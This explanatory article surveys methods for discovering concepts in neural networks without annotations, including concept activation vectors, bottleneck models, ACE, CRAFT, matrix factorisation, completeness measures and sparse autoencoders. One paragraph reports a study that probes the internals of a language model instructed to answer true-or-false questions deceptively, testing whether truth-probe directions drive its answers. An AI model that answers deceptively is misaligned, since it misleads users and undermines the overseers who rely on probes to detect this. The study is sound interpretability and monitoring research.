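# Discovering concepts in neural networks without concept annotations, and testing whether they are interpretable and actionable

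## What it means to discover a concept, understand it and act on it

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers to turn an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as the name of an animal or the next word. Training, rather than a programmer, adjusts the network's millions or billions of internal numbers until the outputs are mostly right, so the people who build it can measure what it does without knowing how it does it. One way to describe the inside of a network is by the concepts it represents. A concept is a property of inputs that a person could recognise and a model could represent, such as "striped" or "legal language".

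In concept discovery, an algorithm searches for such properties without anyone first marking which examples have them. It looks for recurring patterns in data or in the network's internal numbers, and each pattern it returns is a discovered concept, which may match something people recognise or have no clear meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, uses "concept" more loosely, for any reusable unit of information, and notes that a network may rely on some concepts for which people have no word.

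### Activations, directions and probes

Given an input *x*, each layer of a network computes a list of numbers called an activation. An activation *h*(*x*) with *d* entries is a point in *d*-dimensional space, and a direction is a vector *v* in that space. The dot product *v*·*h*(*x*), computed by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products, measures how far the activation extends along *v*. If *v* is a direction for stripes, *v*·*h*(*x*) should be high for a photograph of a zebra and low for one of a polar bear.

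Researchers look at directions as well as single neurons (single entries of the list) because one neuron often responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated things. The hypothesis that every concept has its own direction is contested, though. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which all concepts have their own direction, from a weaker one, in which only some do. They also warn that finding one direction that changes a behaviour doesn't rule out other representations of the same concept elsewhere in the network.

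The established way to find a direction starts from annotations, which mark whether a concept is present in each example. With enough annotated examples, a researcher can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from activations whether the concept is present. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) did this for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They collected photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, ran both through the network, and trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The vector at right angles to the boundary between them is the "concept activation vector" for stripes. Some of their experiments used only 30 images per concept, found with a search engine.

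Kim and colleagues then measured how sensitive the network's answer is to the concept. If *s* is the network's score for "zebra", ∇*s*(*h*(*x*))·*v* is the rate at which that score changes as the activation of photograph *x* moves along *v*. The concept's overall score is the share of zebra photographs for which this rate is positive. Any set of photographs, even a random one, yields a vector, so they repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and accepted a concept only if its scores differed reliably from 0.5.

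A concept bottleneck model builds the annotated concepts into the network. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) studies a version in which one part, *g*, predicts a value for each concept from the input *x*, and another part, *f*, predicts the answer from those values alone, so the whole model is *f*(*g*(*x*)). For a knee X-ray, *g* might predict narrowed joint space and a bone spur, and *f* would turn these into a grade of arthritis. Since the input can affect the answer only through the concept values, a radiologist who sees that the "bone spur" is a flaw in the image can correct that value and get a new grade.

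### What annotations cost and what a fixed list misses

Training such a model takes an annotation for every concept on every training example. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) points out that a dataset with *m* concepts therefore costs *m* times as much to annotate. The standard dataset of bird photographs has 11,788 images and 312 attributes, or about 3.7 million annotations. Few such datasets exist, and researchers reuse them heavily. Of the 123 papers that Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed, 72 used the bird dataset. One of the melanoma datasets they list has only 200 images. Koh and colleagues also found the bird annotations so noisy that they replaced them with a majority vote within each species, so that every crow was labelled as having black wings if most crows were. They used 112 of the attributes.

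Labelling effort matters less for a concept activation vector, which may need only a few dozen images, but whoever trains one has to think of the concept first. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, argued for discovery mainly on the grounds that a method for testing concepts people supply can't find one that nobody thought to test. When they let an algorithm propose the concepts for a widely used image classifier, the most important one for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. They checked 50 training photographs and found a jersey in 48. A person listing concepts for "basketball" might well have left out the jerseys.

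In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues argue that methods for language models have a related bias when they depend on annotations. These methods favour concepts that are easy to annotate, such as tense or pronoun use, whether or not they matter most to the behaviour in question.

Skirzyński and colleagues measured how an incomplete concept list affects accuracy in an artificial task where they knew the right list. Their models sorted drawings of imaginary robots into two types by body parts, including whether the feet were pointed or flat. The feet came in ten shapes, of which the training images showed six, and the list had one concept for each of those six. (They call this list "discovered", but they mean what human annotators would write down after seeing a sample.) In the test images, 40% of the robots had feet of a shape not on the list. The researchers set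 every listed concept to its true value, but this could not add the missing concepts, and a standard bottleneck model classified only 77% of those robots correctly, against 92% of the others. With "pointed or flat" on the list as a single concept, the figures were 91% and 93%.

### What "without concept annotations" can mean

Papers use the phrase for three rather different situations.

An algorithm can use no concept annotations and still depend on other information that people supply. The method of Ghorbani and colleagues groups pieces of images by how similar their activations are in a trained classifier, but it needs to know which class the images belong to. Goyal and colleagues also use no concept annotations, but they sort the model's responses into classes of behaviour, such as refusing a request or complying.

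In others, people annotate only broad concepts and the algorithm looks for finer ones inside them. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) starts with a bottleneck model that represents each concept by a vector. The vectors for "contains vegetables" might also encode "contains onions" and "contains carrots", although nobody annotated either. A later method, in *Digging Deeper* (2026), finds concepts another level down, such as "red apple" within "apple".

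The third situation, in which another model supplies the annotations, is the easiest to misread because no person annotates anything, yet training still depends on annotations. Skirzyński and colleagues, for instance, tested bottleneck models on annotations from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. If CLIP is wrong about a concept, the bottleneck model learns the error.

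A concept discovered without annotations also needs a name. A name describes the concept as a whole ("this direction is for snow"), while an annotation describes a single example ("this photograph has snow in it"). The literature often uses "label" for both, and for the correct answer as well, so they are easy to confuse. The bottleneck models in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) need no annotations, but a person still has to look through images to name each concept, which becomes impractical when there are many concepts. The method in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) finds and names its concepts first, then collects annotations for up to 1,000 images per concept and trains a bottleneck model on them.

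### From a candidate to a test

A typical study first runs many inputs through a network, stores the activations, and fits an algorithm that returns candidate concepts, often as directions. Each candidate is at first just a vector. To see what it responds to, researchers rank the inputs by how strongly they activate it and examine the top ones, which can be revealing. For example, Kim and colleagues trained a vector on photographs of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, and the top three were all pinstripes.

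Next, a person or a language model proposes a name that fits the examples. Finally, the researchers intervene by changing the concept inside the running network and watching the output. They may remove the concept's contribution from the activation (ablation), or steer the network by adding the concept's direction or holding the concept at a chosen strength.

Many studies stop before that. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a software library for explaining language models, describes a four-step procedure that ends by estimating how important each concept is, usually from gradients. A gradient describes how the output responds to a very small change, so the estimate may be inaccurate for a large one, such as removing a concept altogether.

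### Interpretable and actionable

A discovered concept is interpretable if people, or a tested stand-in for them, can say what it responds to and predict when it will respond. Predicting is harder than naming. Someone who sees ten snowy photographs that activate a concept can easily name it "snow", but they must also be able to use that name to predict which new photographs will activate it. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of prediction to whole models in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*. They hold that a model is interpretable only if a user can predict its outputs, but that this isn't enough, since a user can predict outputs without understanding what happens inside the model.

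A discovered concept is actionable if changing it changes the model's output in the way its name implies. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for research whose insights lead people to decisions they would not otherwise have made, such as collecting different training data. A concept could be actionable in this broader sense without meeting the narrower definition.

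An experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) helps distinguish the two properties. Researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. After seeing ten of its predictions, 12 of 27 graduate students mentioned the snow or background as a possible cue. That number rose to 25 once they had also seen which parts of the images drove the predictions.

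If someone runs a discovery algorithm on such a classifier without knowing what the classifier relies on, and gets back one direction, there are four possibilities.

| The direction is... | Photographs that activate it most | Result of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| clear and used | all show snow | huskies in snow change from "wolf" to "husky" |
| clear but unused | all show snow | no answer changes |
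| used but impossible to name | a fence, a dark muzzle, an empty hillside | many answers change |
| neither | a similar jumble | no answer changes |

A direction can be actionable only if it is both clear and used. If nobody can name a direction, there is no name from which to predict how removing it should change the output, however large the effect. Even a clear direction with a large effect may not be actionable. If removing "snow" made the classifier answer "wolf" more often, the direction would affect the output, but not in the way its name implies.

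A clear but unused direction is the most likely to mislead. Suppose the classifier identifies wolves by the shape of the muzzle, but its activations also register snow. Because the wolves in the photographs stand in snow, the snow direction will be high nearly every time the answer is "wolf". The examples will look convincing and the correlation will be strong, even though the direction has no effect on the answer. More photographs of the same kind won't reveal this. Photographs of wolves on grass would show whether snow in the picture affects the answer, but finding out whether this particular direction does requires changing it.

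A concept can be actionable in a model even if it doesn't cause the predicted outcome in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which goes along with arthritis but doesn't cause it. A model can still use swelling to predict arthritis, and changing the model's value for swelling can change its prediction. Similarly, a snow direction can be actionable in a classifier that relies on snow to tell wolves from huskies, even though snow has no effect on which animal it is.

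The gap between what a probe can detect and what a model uses also appears in real networks. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of the language model BERT and measured the effect on its word predictions. How well a probe could detect a property did not correlate with how much its predictions depended on that property.

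In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analyzed a single probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model that they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They ranked its units, called latents, once by how closely each latent's direction aligned with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to that latent. Only about 12% of the top latents appeared in both rankings. Removing latents from this overlap flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing equally large sets of latents that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%.

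The contrast was usually smaller than the 27% suggests. Across five repetitions with resampled data, the overlapping latents flipped 10.5% of answers and the probe-only latents 5.9%. On statements not used in the ranking, the rates were 12.2% and 8.5%. So latents aligned with the probe do affect the answers somewhat, and more than random ones do, but in this one model and task, alignment was a poor guide to which of them mattered.

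## Concepts as clusters and as parts that add up

The first methods for discovering concepts in image classifiers used statistical techniques much older than deep learning. Some sort activations into groups, and others split each activation into parts that add up to it. Researchers still use both kinds, often as baselines for newer methods.

### Sorting pieces of images into groups

Ghorbani and colleagues named their 2019 method ACE, for Automated Concept-based Explanation. It starts from a trained classifier and a few dozen images of one class, such as police vans, and has five steps:

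1. Cut each image into segments of similar colour and texture. The researchers did this three times per image, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to catch objects, parts and textures.
2. Resize each segment to the classifier's input size, fill the area around it with a plain value, and record the activation at a late layer.
3. Group the activations with *k*-means, an algorithm that places *k* centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, and moves the centres until the groups settle.
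4. Discard segments that lie far from the centre of their group. Asphalt appears in almost every picture of a police van and forms its own group, but a patch of grass from a single picture should drop out.
5. Score each group's importance with Kim and colleagues' gradient-based measure.

Researchers ran ACE on 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and tested some of the resulting groups on 30 people. In one test, participants correctly picked the odd one out among six images 99% of the time with ACE's groups and 97% of the time with hand-labeled concepts. Both figures are so close to 100% that the test could hardly have shown one set to be better. In another test, participants judged ACE's groups more meaningful than random segments of the same class 95.6% of the time. They agreed less when asked to describe a group in one word, with 56% on average choosing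 the most common word or a synonym.

To test whether the concepts mattered to the classifier, the researchers took 1,000 other photographs, matched each segment to its nearest concept, and deleted or added segments one concept at a time. After they deleted the five most important concepts, the classifier misclassified more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly. With only those five concepts present, it kept roughly 80% of its original accuracy. The researchers also pasted segments of a class's top four concepts at random places on a blank image. For 20 classes, including zebra, the classifier named the right class for more than 80% of these collages, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Some of the errors in the deletion test may come from the holes left in the images, because images with holes are unlike anything in the training data.

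ACE is still in use. *Explainability of Deep Learning-Based Plant Disease Classifiers Through Automated Concept Identification* (2024) applies it to crop diseases, and *FastCAV* (2025) replaces ACE's method of computing the concept vectors for its last step with a faster one. But in *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) pointed out that ACE's plain filling around the segments may bias the activations, that discarding outliers loses information, and that each segment can belong to only one group, which is a problem whenever a segment shows two things at once.

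### Splitting activations into parts

Matrix factorisation allows a patch to contain several concepts. Let *A* be a table of activations with one row per image patch and one column per neuron. The algorithm adjusts two smaller tables, *U* and *W*, to minimise the sum of squared differences between *A* and the product *UW*. Each row of *W* is a concept's direction, and each row of *U* lists how much of each concept a patch contains. Nonnegative matrix factorisation requires every entry of *U* and *W* to be zero or greater, so concepts can add to an activation but never cancel one another.

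Suppose a layer has three neurons and there are two concepts, with directions (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Three patches contain them in these amounts:

| Patch | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Activation (row of *A*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2·(1, 0, 1) = (2, 0, 2) |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 3·(0, 1, 1) = (0, 3, 3) |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | (1, 0, 1) + (0, 1, 1) = (1, 1, 2) |

Setting the amount of concept 1 in the third patch to 0 and multiplying again removes the concept, which changes the activation from (1, 1, 2) to (0, 1, 1). The third neuron only falls from 2 to 1 because both concepts contribute to it, so switching that neuron off would have damaged both.

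The new activation can then go through the rest of the network. Suppose the rest computes a class score of 2*a*₁ − *a*₂ + *a*₃ from the three neurons. Removing concept 1 from the third patch lowers its score from 3 to 0. Removing concept 2 instead leaves the activation (1, 0, 1), which still scores 3, so concept 2 is present in the patch but has no effect on this class score.

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues based their method, ICE, on this kind of arithmetic in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (2020). They credit Olah and colleagues with factoring image activations this way in 2018. ICE works on the last layer before the classifier averages over positions in the image and computes a weighted sum. Both steps are linear, so each concept has a fixed weight for a given class (3 and 0 in the example), and the concepts' contributions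 add up to the score.

Strictly, the concepts' contributions add up to the score of the reconstructed activation *UW*, which differs slightly from *A*. ICE can measure the effect of this difference by passing the reconstruction back through the classifier. With 30 or more concepts per class, replacing the original activations with reconstructions lowered accuracy by 2 to 5%.

### Finer concepts and a different measure of importance

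CRAFT also uses nonnegative factorisation, but on rectangular crops, which need no filling. It collects images that the model assigns to a class, correctly or not, so that the concepts can help explain mistakes. In one example, a classifier labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". The two most influential concepts looked like dirt and ski pants, both common in photographs of people shovelling.

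A concept found near the output may mix several things, because late layers group whatever belongs to the same class. CRAFT separates them recursively. It takes the 10% of crops in which the concept is strongest, records their activations at an earlier layer, and factors those into sub-concepts. Fel, Picard and colleagues asked 36 machine-learning experts and 37 laypeople to find the odd one out among five crops of the same class. Laypeople did better with sub-concepts than with the original concepts (67% against 61%). Experts improved from 70% to 75%, but that difference could be due to chance.

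For importance, CRAFT replaces the gradient-based score that ACE uses with one based on larger changes. It multiplies each concept's amount by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation, and records the output *Y*. After many repetitions, the importance of concept *i* is its total Sobol index:

*S*ᵢ = (average variance of *Y* when only concept *i*'s multiplier varies) / (total variance of *Y*)

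In the third patch above, *Y* = 3*m*₁ + 0*m*₂, where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the multipliers, so concept 1 has an index of 1 and concept 2 an index of 0. In a nonlinear network the index also includes effects that a concept has only in combination with others. The class score fell faster when the researchers deleted concepts in order of this index than when they used the gradient-based ranking.

In the main human study of CRAFT, participants saw a classifier's answers, with or without an explanation, and then predicted its answers on new images. For a biased husky-or-wolf classifier, they were right 94% of the time with CRAFT, 71% with ACE and 62% with no explanation. Some of CRAFT's lead came from heatmaps that show where each concept is in the image, which ACE lacks. Without the heatmaps, CRAFT's score was 85%, which is the fairer comparison. On a task with leaves, the scores were 86% with CRAFT,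 79% with ACE and 75% with no explanation. On a task that involved telling red foxes from kit foxes, people again did better with CRAFT (52%) than with ACE (47%), but they did best with no explanation (60%).

### A patch that contains two concepts

The third patch in the example, (1, 1, 2), contains equal amounts of both concepts, and it shows how the methods differ.

With two groups, *k*-means puts patches 1 and 3 together because they are the closest pair, and places their centre at (1.5, 0.5, 2). Patch 3 then counts entirely as an example of the same concept as patch 1, so the description leaves out its other half.

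Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most around their average. For these three patches, the first direction is about (0.52, −0.81, −0.29), which is 0.52 times concept 1 minus 0.81 times concept 2. It accounts for 98% of the variation and reconstructs patch 3 as roughly (1.2, 1.0, 2.2), which is closer than the *k*-means centre. But this direction contrasts two concepts, and a person would struggle to name it. A patch with 0.8 units of concept 2 and no concept 1 would get almost the same score on it as patch 3.

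Nonnegative factorisation recovers the two original directions, up to scale, and finds both in patch 3. It succeeds here because patches 1 and 2 each contain a single concept and it cannot use negative amounts to build a contrast. On messier data, several factorisations may fit equally well.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that clustering, principal component analysis and nonnegative matrix factorisation all minimise the same error between *A* and *UW*, under different constraints. Clustering allows each patch only one concept, principal component analysis requires components to be at right angles, and nonnegative matrix factorisation allows no factor values below zero. Sparse autoencoders fit the same equation but limit how many concepts each input may use.

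They compared the three methods on a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. Zhang and colleagues had already tested them with people, who saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose which of five sets of examples the concept belonged to.

| | Clustering | Principal components | Nonnegative factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error (Fel, Boutin and colleagues) | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
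| Change in concepts between data samples (same source) | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Correct matches, ResNet-50 on ImageNet (Zhang and colleagues) | 66% | 38% | 74% |
| Correct matches, Inception-V3 on ImageNet (same source) | 45% | 40% | 63% |
| Correct matches, ResNet-50 on birds (same source) | 79% | 57% | 81% |

Principal components reconstruct activations best, but people understand them least, and they change most when the data change. They may also miss a part that appears in every image, such as the head in pictures of dogs, because it adds nothing to the variation. Nonnegative factors clearly outperformed principal components in all three of Zhang and colleagues' settings. Their advantage over clustering is less certain, since it was statistically significant only for Inception-V3.

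The participants' confidence was a poor indicator of their accuracy. With the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, they were about 78% confident on average with either principal components or nonnegative factors, but they were right half as often with principal components.

Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, tried to keep the efficiency of such directions while separating the concepts mixed within them. They computed singular vectors, which are closely related to principal components, and ranked them by how strongly the class score depends on them. They then clustered the images that activate each top vector. The leading vector for "police van" responded to both dogs and the vans' markings, and clustering split it into one direction for each.

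Zeroing the weights most closely tied to the top five directions lowered accuracy on held-out images from 76.2% to 67.6%. Zeroing random weights lowered it to 73.4%, so about a third of the drop was not specific to the chosen weights.

### How much a set of concepts leaves out

Ten concepts may each be clear and important and still miss most of what a network relies on. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a measure of this. They throw away the activation, keep only the concept values, and train a small network to rebuild an activation from them. The original model's remaining layers then produce an answer. Completeness is

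η = (accuracy from the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the full model − accuracy of guessing).

If a two-class model is right 90% of the time and predictions from the concepts alone are right 82% of the time, completeness is (82 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 0.8, where 50% is the accuracy of random guessing.

Completeness is measured for a whole set of concepts, and it can be hard to divide among them. Suppose a model answers "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, and each is present half the time, independently of the other. Knowing whether one concept is present predicts the answer no better than guessing, so either concept alone has a completeness of 0, while the pair has a completeness of 1.

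Yeh and colleagues divide the credit among the concepts using ConceptSHAP, a version of Shapley values from game theory. A concept's share is the average increase in completeness when it is added, taken over every possible order of adding the concepts one at a time. In this example, each concept adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so each gets ½. The shares should always add up to the completeness of the set.

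The researchers also built a discovery method that searches for a complete set of concepts while keeping each concept close to real examples and different from the others. They tested it on artificial pictures in which only 5 of 15 shapes affected the answers. Participants identified all five shapes from this method's example patches, compared with about 3.9 using principal components and 3 using ACE.

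On film reviews, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97, although their listed shares add up to only 0.90. Appending phrases typical of the most negative concept to reviews lowered the model's average score from 0.516 to 0.103, and appending phrases typical of the most positive one raised it to 0.678.

Concepts can have high completeness and still be hard to understand. In the three-patch example, we could replace the two amounts with their sum and their difference. Completeness would stay exactly the same, because the original amounts can be worked out from these two values. But patches 1 and 3 would have the same sum, 2, although one contains a single concept and the other contains both, so someone looking at the patches with the highest sums would see a mixture. Yeh and colleagues suggest that a complete but incomprehensible set may mean that the network relies on concepts people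 find hard to grasp. It may also mean that the algorithm found unhelpful directions for concepts that would be easy to understand.

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, made the link between reconstruction and completeness precise. They measure completeness by how well the concepts can recover the model's own outputs, rather than the correct answers. If a change in the activation can change the output by at most *L* times as much, then

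error in recovering the outputs ≤ *L* × reconstruction error.

The inequality holds however the concepts were found. In tests on a ResNet-50 with *k*-means, principal components, nonnegative factors and two kinds of autoencoder, the output error was only about a tenth to a quarter of this limit. An algorithm that reconstructs activations well will therefore be nearly complete almost automatically, but the researchers stress that it takes a separate test to tell whether its concepts mean anything.

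### Searching for concepts that change the answer

A complete set can also contain clear but unused concepts. In *Explaining Language Model Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the example that an algorithm may find a weather concept in negative film reviews because "hot" often appears next to "mess".

HI-Concept extends Yeh and colleagues' approach and looks for concepts' effects on predictions during discovery. At each training step, it sets some concepts to zero, rebuilds the activation, and measures how much the prediction changes. The training objective rewards large changes, along with accurate reconstruction and faithful predictions.

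When the language model Llama-7B sorted news articles by topic, ten principal components recovered 85% of its answers, but removing one of them changed that figure by only 0.03 percentage points on average. HI-Concept recovered 82%, and removing one of its concepts changed the figure by 27.8 points.

That comparison favours HI-Concept because the researchers trained it to produce large effects of this kind, and the other methods were not trained to do so. The effects also pass through the network that rebuilds the activation, which may have learned to change its output sharply when a concept is missing. If so, the measurement would overstate how much Llama relies on the concept.

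A human study gives more independent evidence. Participants predicted which topic a model would assign to 100 news articles, first without help and then with highlighted words and keywords. Their accuracy rose from 72.5% to 80.5% with HI-Concept's explanations. Some of that gain could come from seeing the same articles twice, but accuracy fell to 68.5% with explanations from Yeh and colleagues' method.

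## Concepts as sparse directions in a model's activations

The methods described so far usually return a few dozen concepts at most, for one class or task. A language model deals with law, chemistry, football and many languages, so a single layer may well represent more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders for language models to handle this case.

### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

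Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A neuron in an image classifier responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A space with *d* dimensions can hold only *d* directions at right angles to one another, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the number of directions almost at right angles can grow exponentially with *d*. Because these directions overlap, an active concept also shifts the activation slightly along the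 directions of other concepts, which is called interference. If each concept is rare, few are active at once, and the network can filter out much of the interference.

Elhage and colleagues saw this in a tiny network that had to store five artificial concepts of differing importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same kind of network and distinguishes partial superposition, in which directions overlap but some concepts have no direction, from full superposition, in which every concept has one.

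Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a model with a single on-or-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only in context A, the model predicts perfectly there but splits its prediction evenly among three words in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two words, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training would therefore favour the neuron that mixes two contexts. This helped persuade the researchers to stop trying to build language models whose neurons each represent one concept, and to look instead for directions that do so in models that are already trained.

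### Three concepts in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two neurons and three concepts, whose directions have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart: *d*₁ = (1, 0), *d*₂ = (−½, √3/2) and *d*₃ = (−½, −√3/2). The dot product of any two of them is −½. A simple encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and replaces negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU.

| Active concepts | Activation | Dot products | Encoder's reading |
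|---|---|---|---|
| 1, at strength 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2, both at strength 1 | (½, √3/2) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1 at strength 2, and 2 at strength 1 | (1½, √3/2) | 1½, 0, −1½ | 1½, 0, 0 |
| all three, at strength 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The encoder recovers a single active concept exactly, because ReLU removes the interference. When two concepts are active at strength 1, it outputs 0.5 for each. If one of the two is twice as strong as the other, it outputs 0 for the weaker one. Three equally strong concepts cancel out, so it outputs 0 for all of them.

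How much this matters depends on how often concepts occur together. With three independent concepts, each active 1% of the time, about 99% of the inputs that contain any concept contain exactly one. If each is active half the time, only 43% do.

A more powerful algorithm could do better on the second row by searching for the smallest non-negative strengths that add up to (½, √3/2), which are 1 and 1. *Matching pursuit*, for instance, picks one direction at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next, and *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) bases an autoencoder on it. Bricken and colleagues chose a simpler encoder because they worried that a very powerful method might recover concepts that the network itself, with its much simpler operations, couldn't extract from its activations.

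### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

In a real network nobody knows the directions in advance, so a sparse autoencoder has to learn them from stored activations. For an activation *h* with *d* entries and a dictionary of *n* latents, where *n* is usually much larger than *d*, it computes

*z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ)

*ĥ* = *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₙ*d*ₙ

The first line, the encoder, computes a score for each latent using learned weights *W*ₑ and offsets *b*ₑ, and sets negative scores to zero. The second line, the decoder, rebuilds the activation by adding up the latents' directions, each scaled by its value in *z*, plus a fixed offset *b*. Apart from the offset, this is the same sum of parts as in matrix factorisation, but with more directions than neurons. Each latent's encoder weights, which determine when it is active, are separate from its decoder direction, which determines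 what it adds.

Training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₙ).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that pushes most latents to zero on any given input. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild activations from hundreds of latents at once, and none of them would have to mean anything. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) multiplies each *z* in the penalty by the length of its direction, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the *z* values and lengthening the directions.

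The penalty also shrinks the latents' values. Suppose one concept is active at strength 1 and its latent has exactly the right direction. If the latent's value is *a*, the loss is (1 − *a*)² + λ*a*, which is lowest at *a* = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the latent's value is 0.9 instead of 1. This shrinkage is one reason later versions limit the number of active latents directly.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used TopK, which keeps the *k* highest scores for each input and needs no penalty. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduced a version that applies the limit across a batch of inputs, so that complicated inputs can use more latents than simple ones. As Barez and colleagues explain, this version switches to a fixed threshold after training, because the result for one input should not depend on the others in its batch. *Jumping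 Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) used JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent, keeps scores above it unchanged, and penalises the number of active latents instead of the sum of their scores.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose four latents score 5, 4, 3 and 0.2 on one token and 2, 0.3, −1 and −2 on another:

| Version | Rule in this example | Kept for first token | Kept for second token |
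|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | drop negative scores | 5, 4, 3, 0.2 | 2, 0.3 |
| TopK | keep 2 per token | 5, 4 | 2, 0.3 |
| BatchTopK | keep 4 across both tokens | 5, 4, 3 | 2 |
| JumpReLU | thresholds of 1, 1, 1 and 0.1 | 5, 4, 3, 0.2 | 2 |

### What the reconstruction leaves out

None of these versions rebuilds activations perfectly, and the leftover *h* − *ĥ* may contain information that the model needs. To measure the damage, researchers run the model on *ĥ* instead of *h*. Zhang and colleagues did this with factorised activations, and Gao and colleagues did it with an autoencoder of 16 million latents on GPT-4. The autoencoder scored 98.2% on a common scale where zeroing the activations counts as 0% and leaving them alone counts as 100%. But GPT-4's predictions were then only as good as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. Zeroing a whole layer ruins the model, so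 even a poor reconstruction scores well on this scale.

Researchers who change a latent in a running model can avoid this damage by adding the leftover error back, so that the output changes only because of the change to the latent.

A small reconstruction error doesn't prove that a dictionary is good. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited latents could have one for every possible direction and reconstruct each activation with just one latent, without revealing any structure.

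### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

Bricken and colleagues began with a language model that had a single layer of 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues then applied the method to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. Later studies have often used smaller open models, on which it is practical to train and compare many autoencoders. These studies include *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), which needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor for each autoencoder.

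| Study | Model | Latents | How researchers judged them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | one-layer model | 512 to 131,072 | blinded scoring by a researcher; predictions by a language model |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1, 4 and 34 million | ratings and predictions by Claude 3 Opus |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 16 million | model's loss; 61 known concepts; simple explanations; effects of removal |
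| Bussmann and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 65,536 | standard benchmark; predictions by GPT-4o mini |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3-8B | 73,728 and 131,072 | reconstruction; machine-scored names; known concepts; editing |

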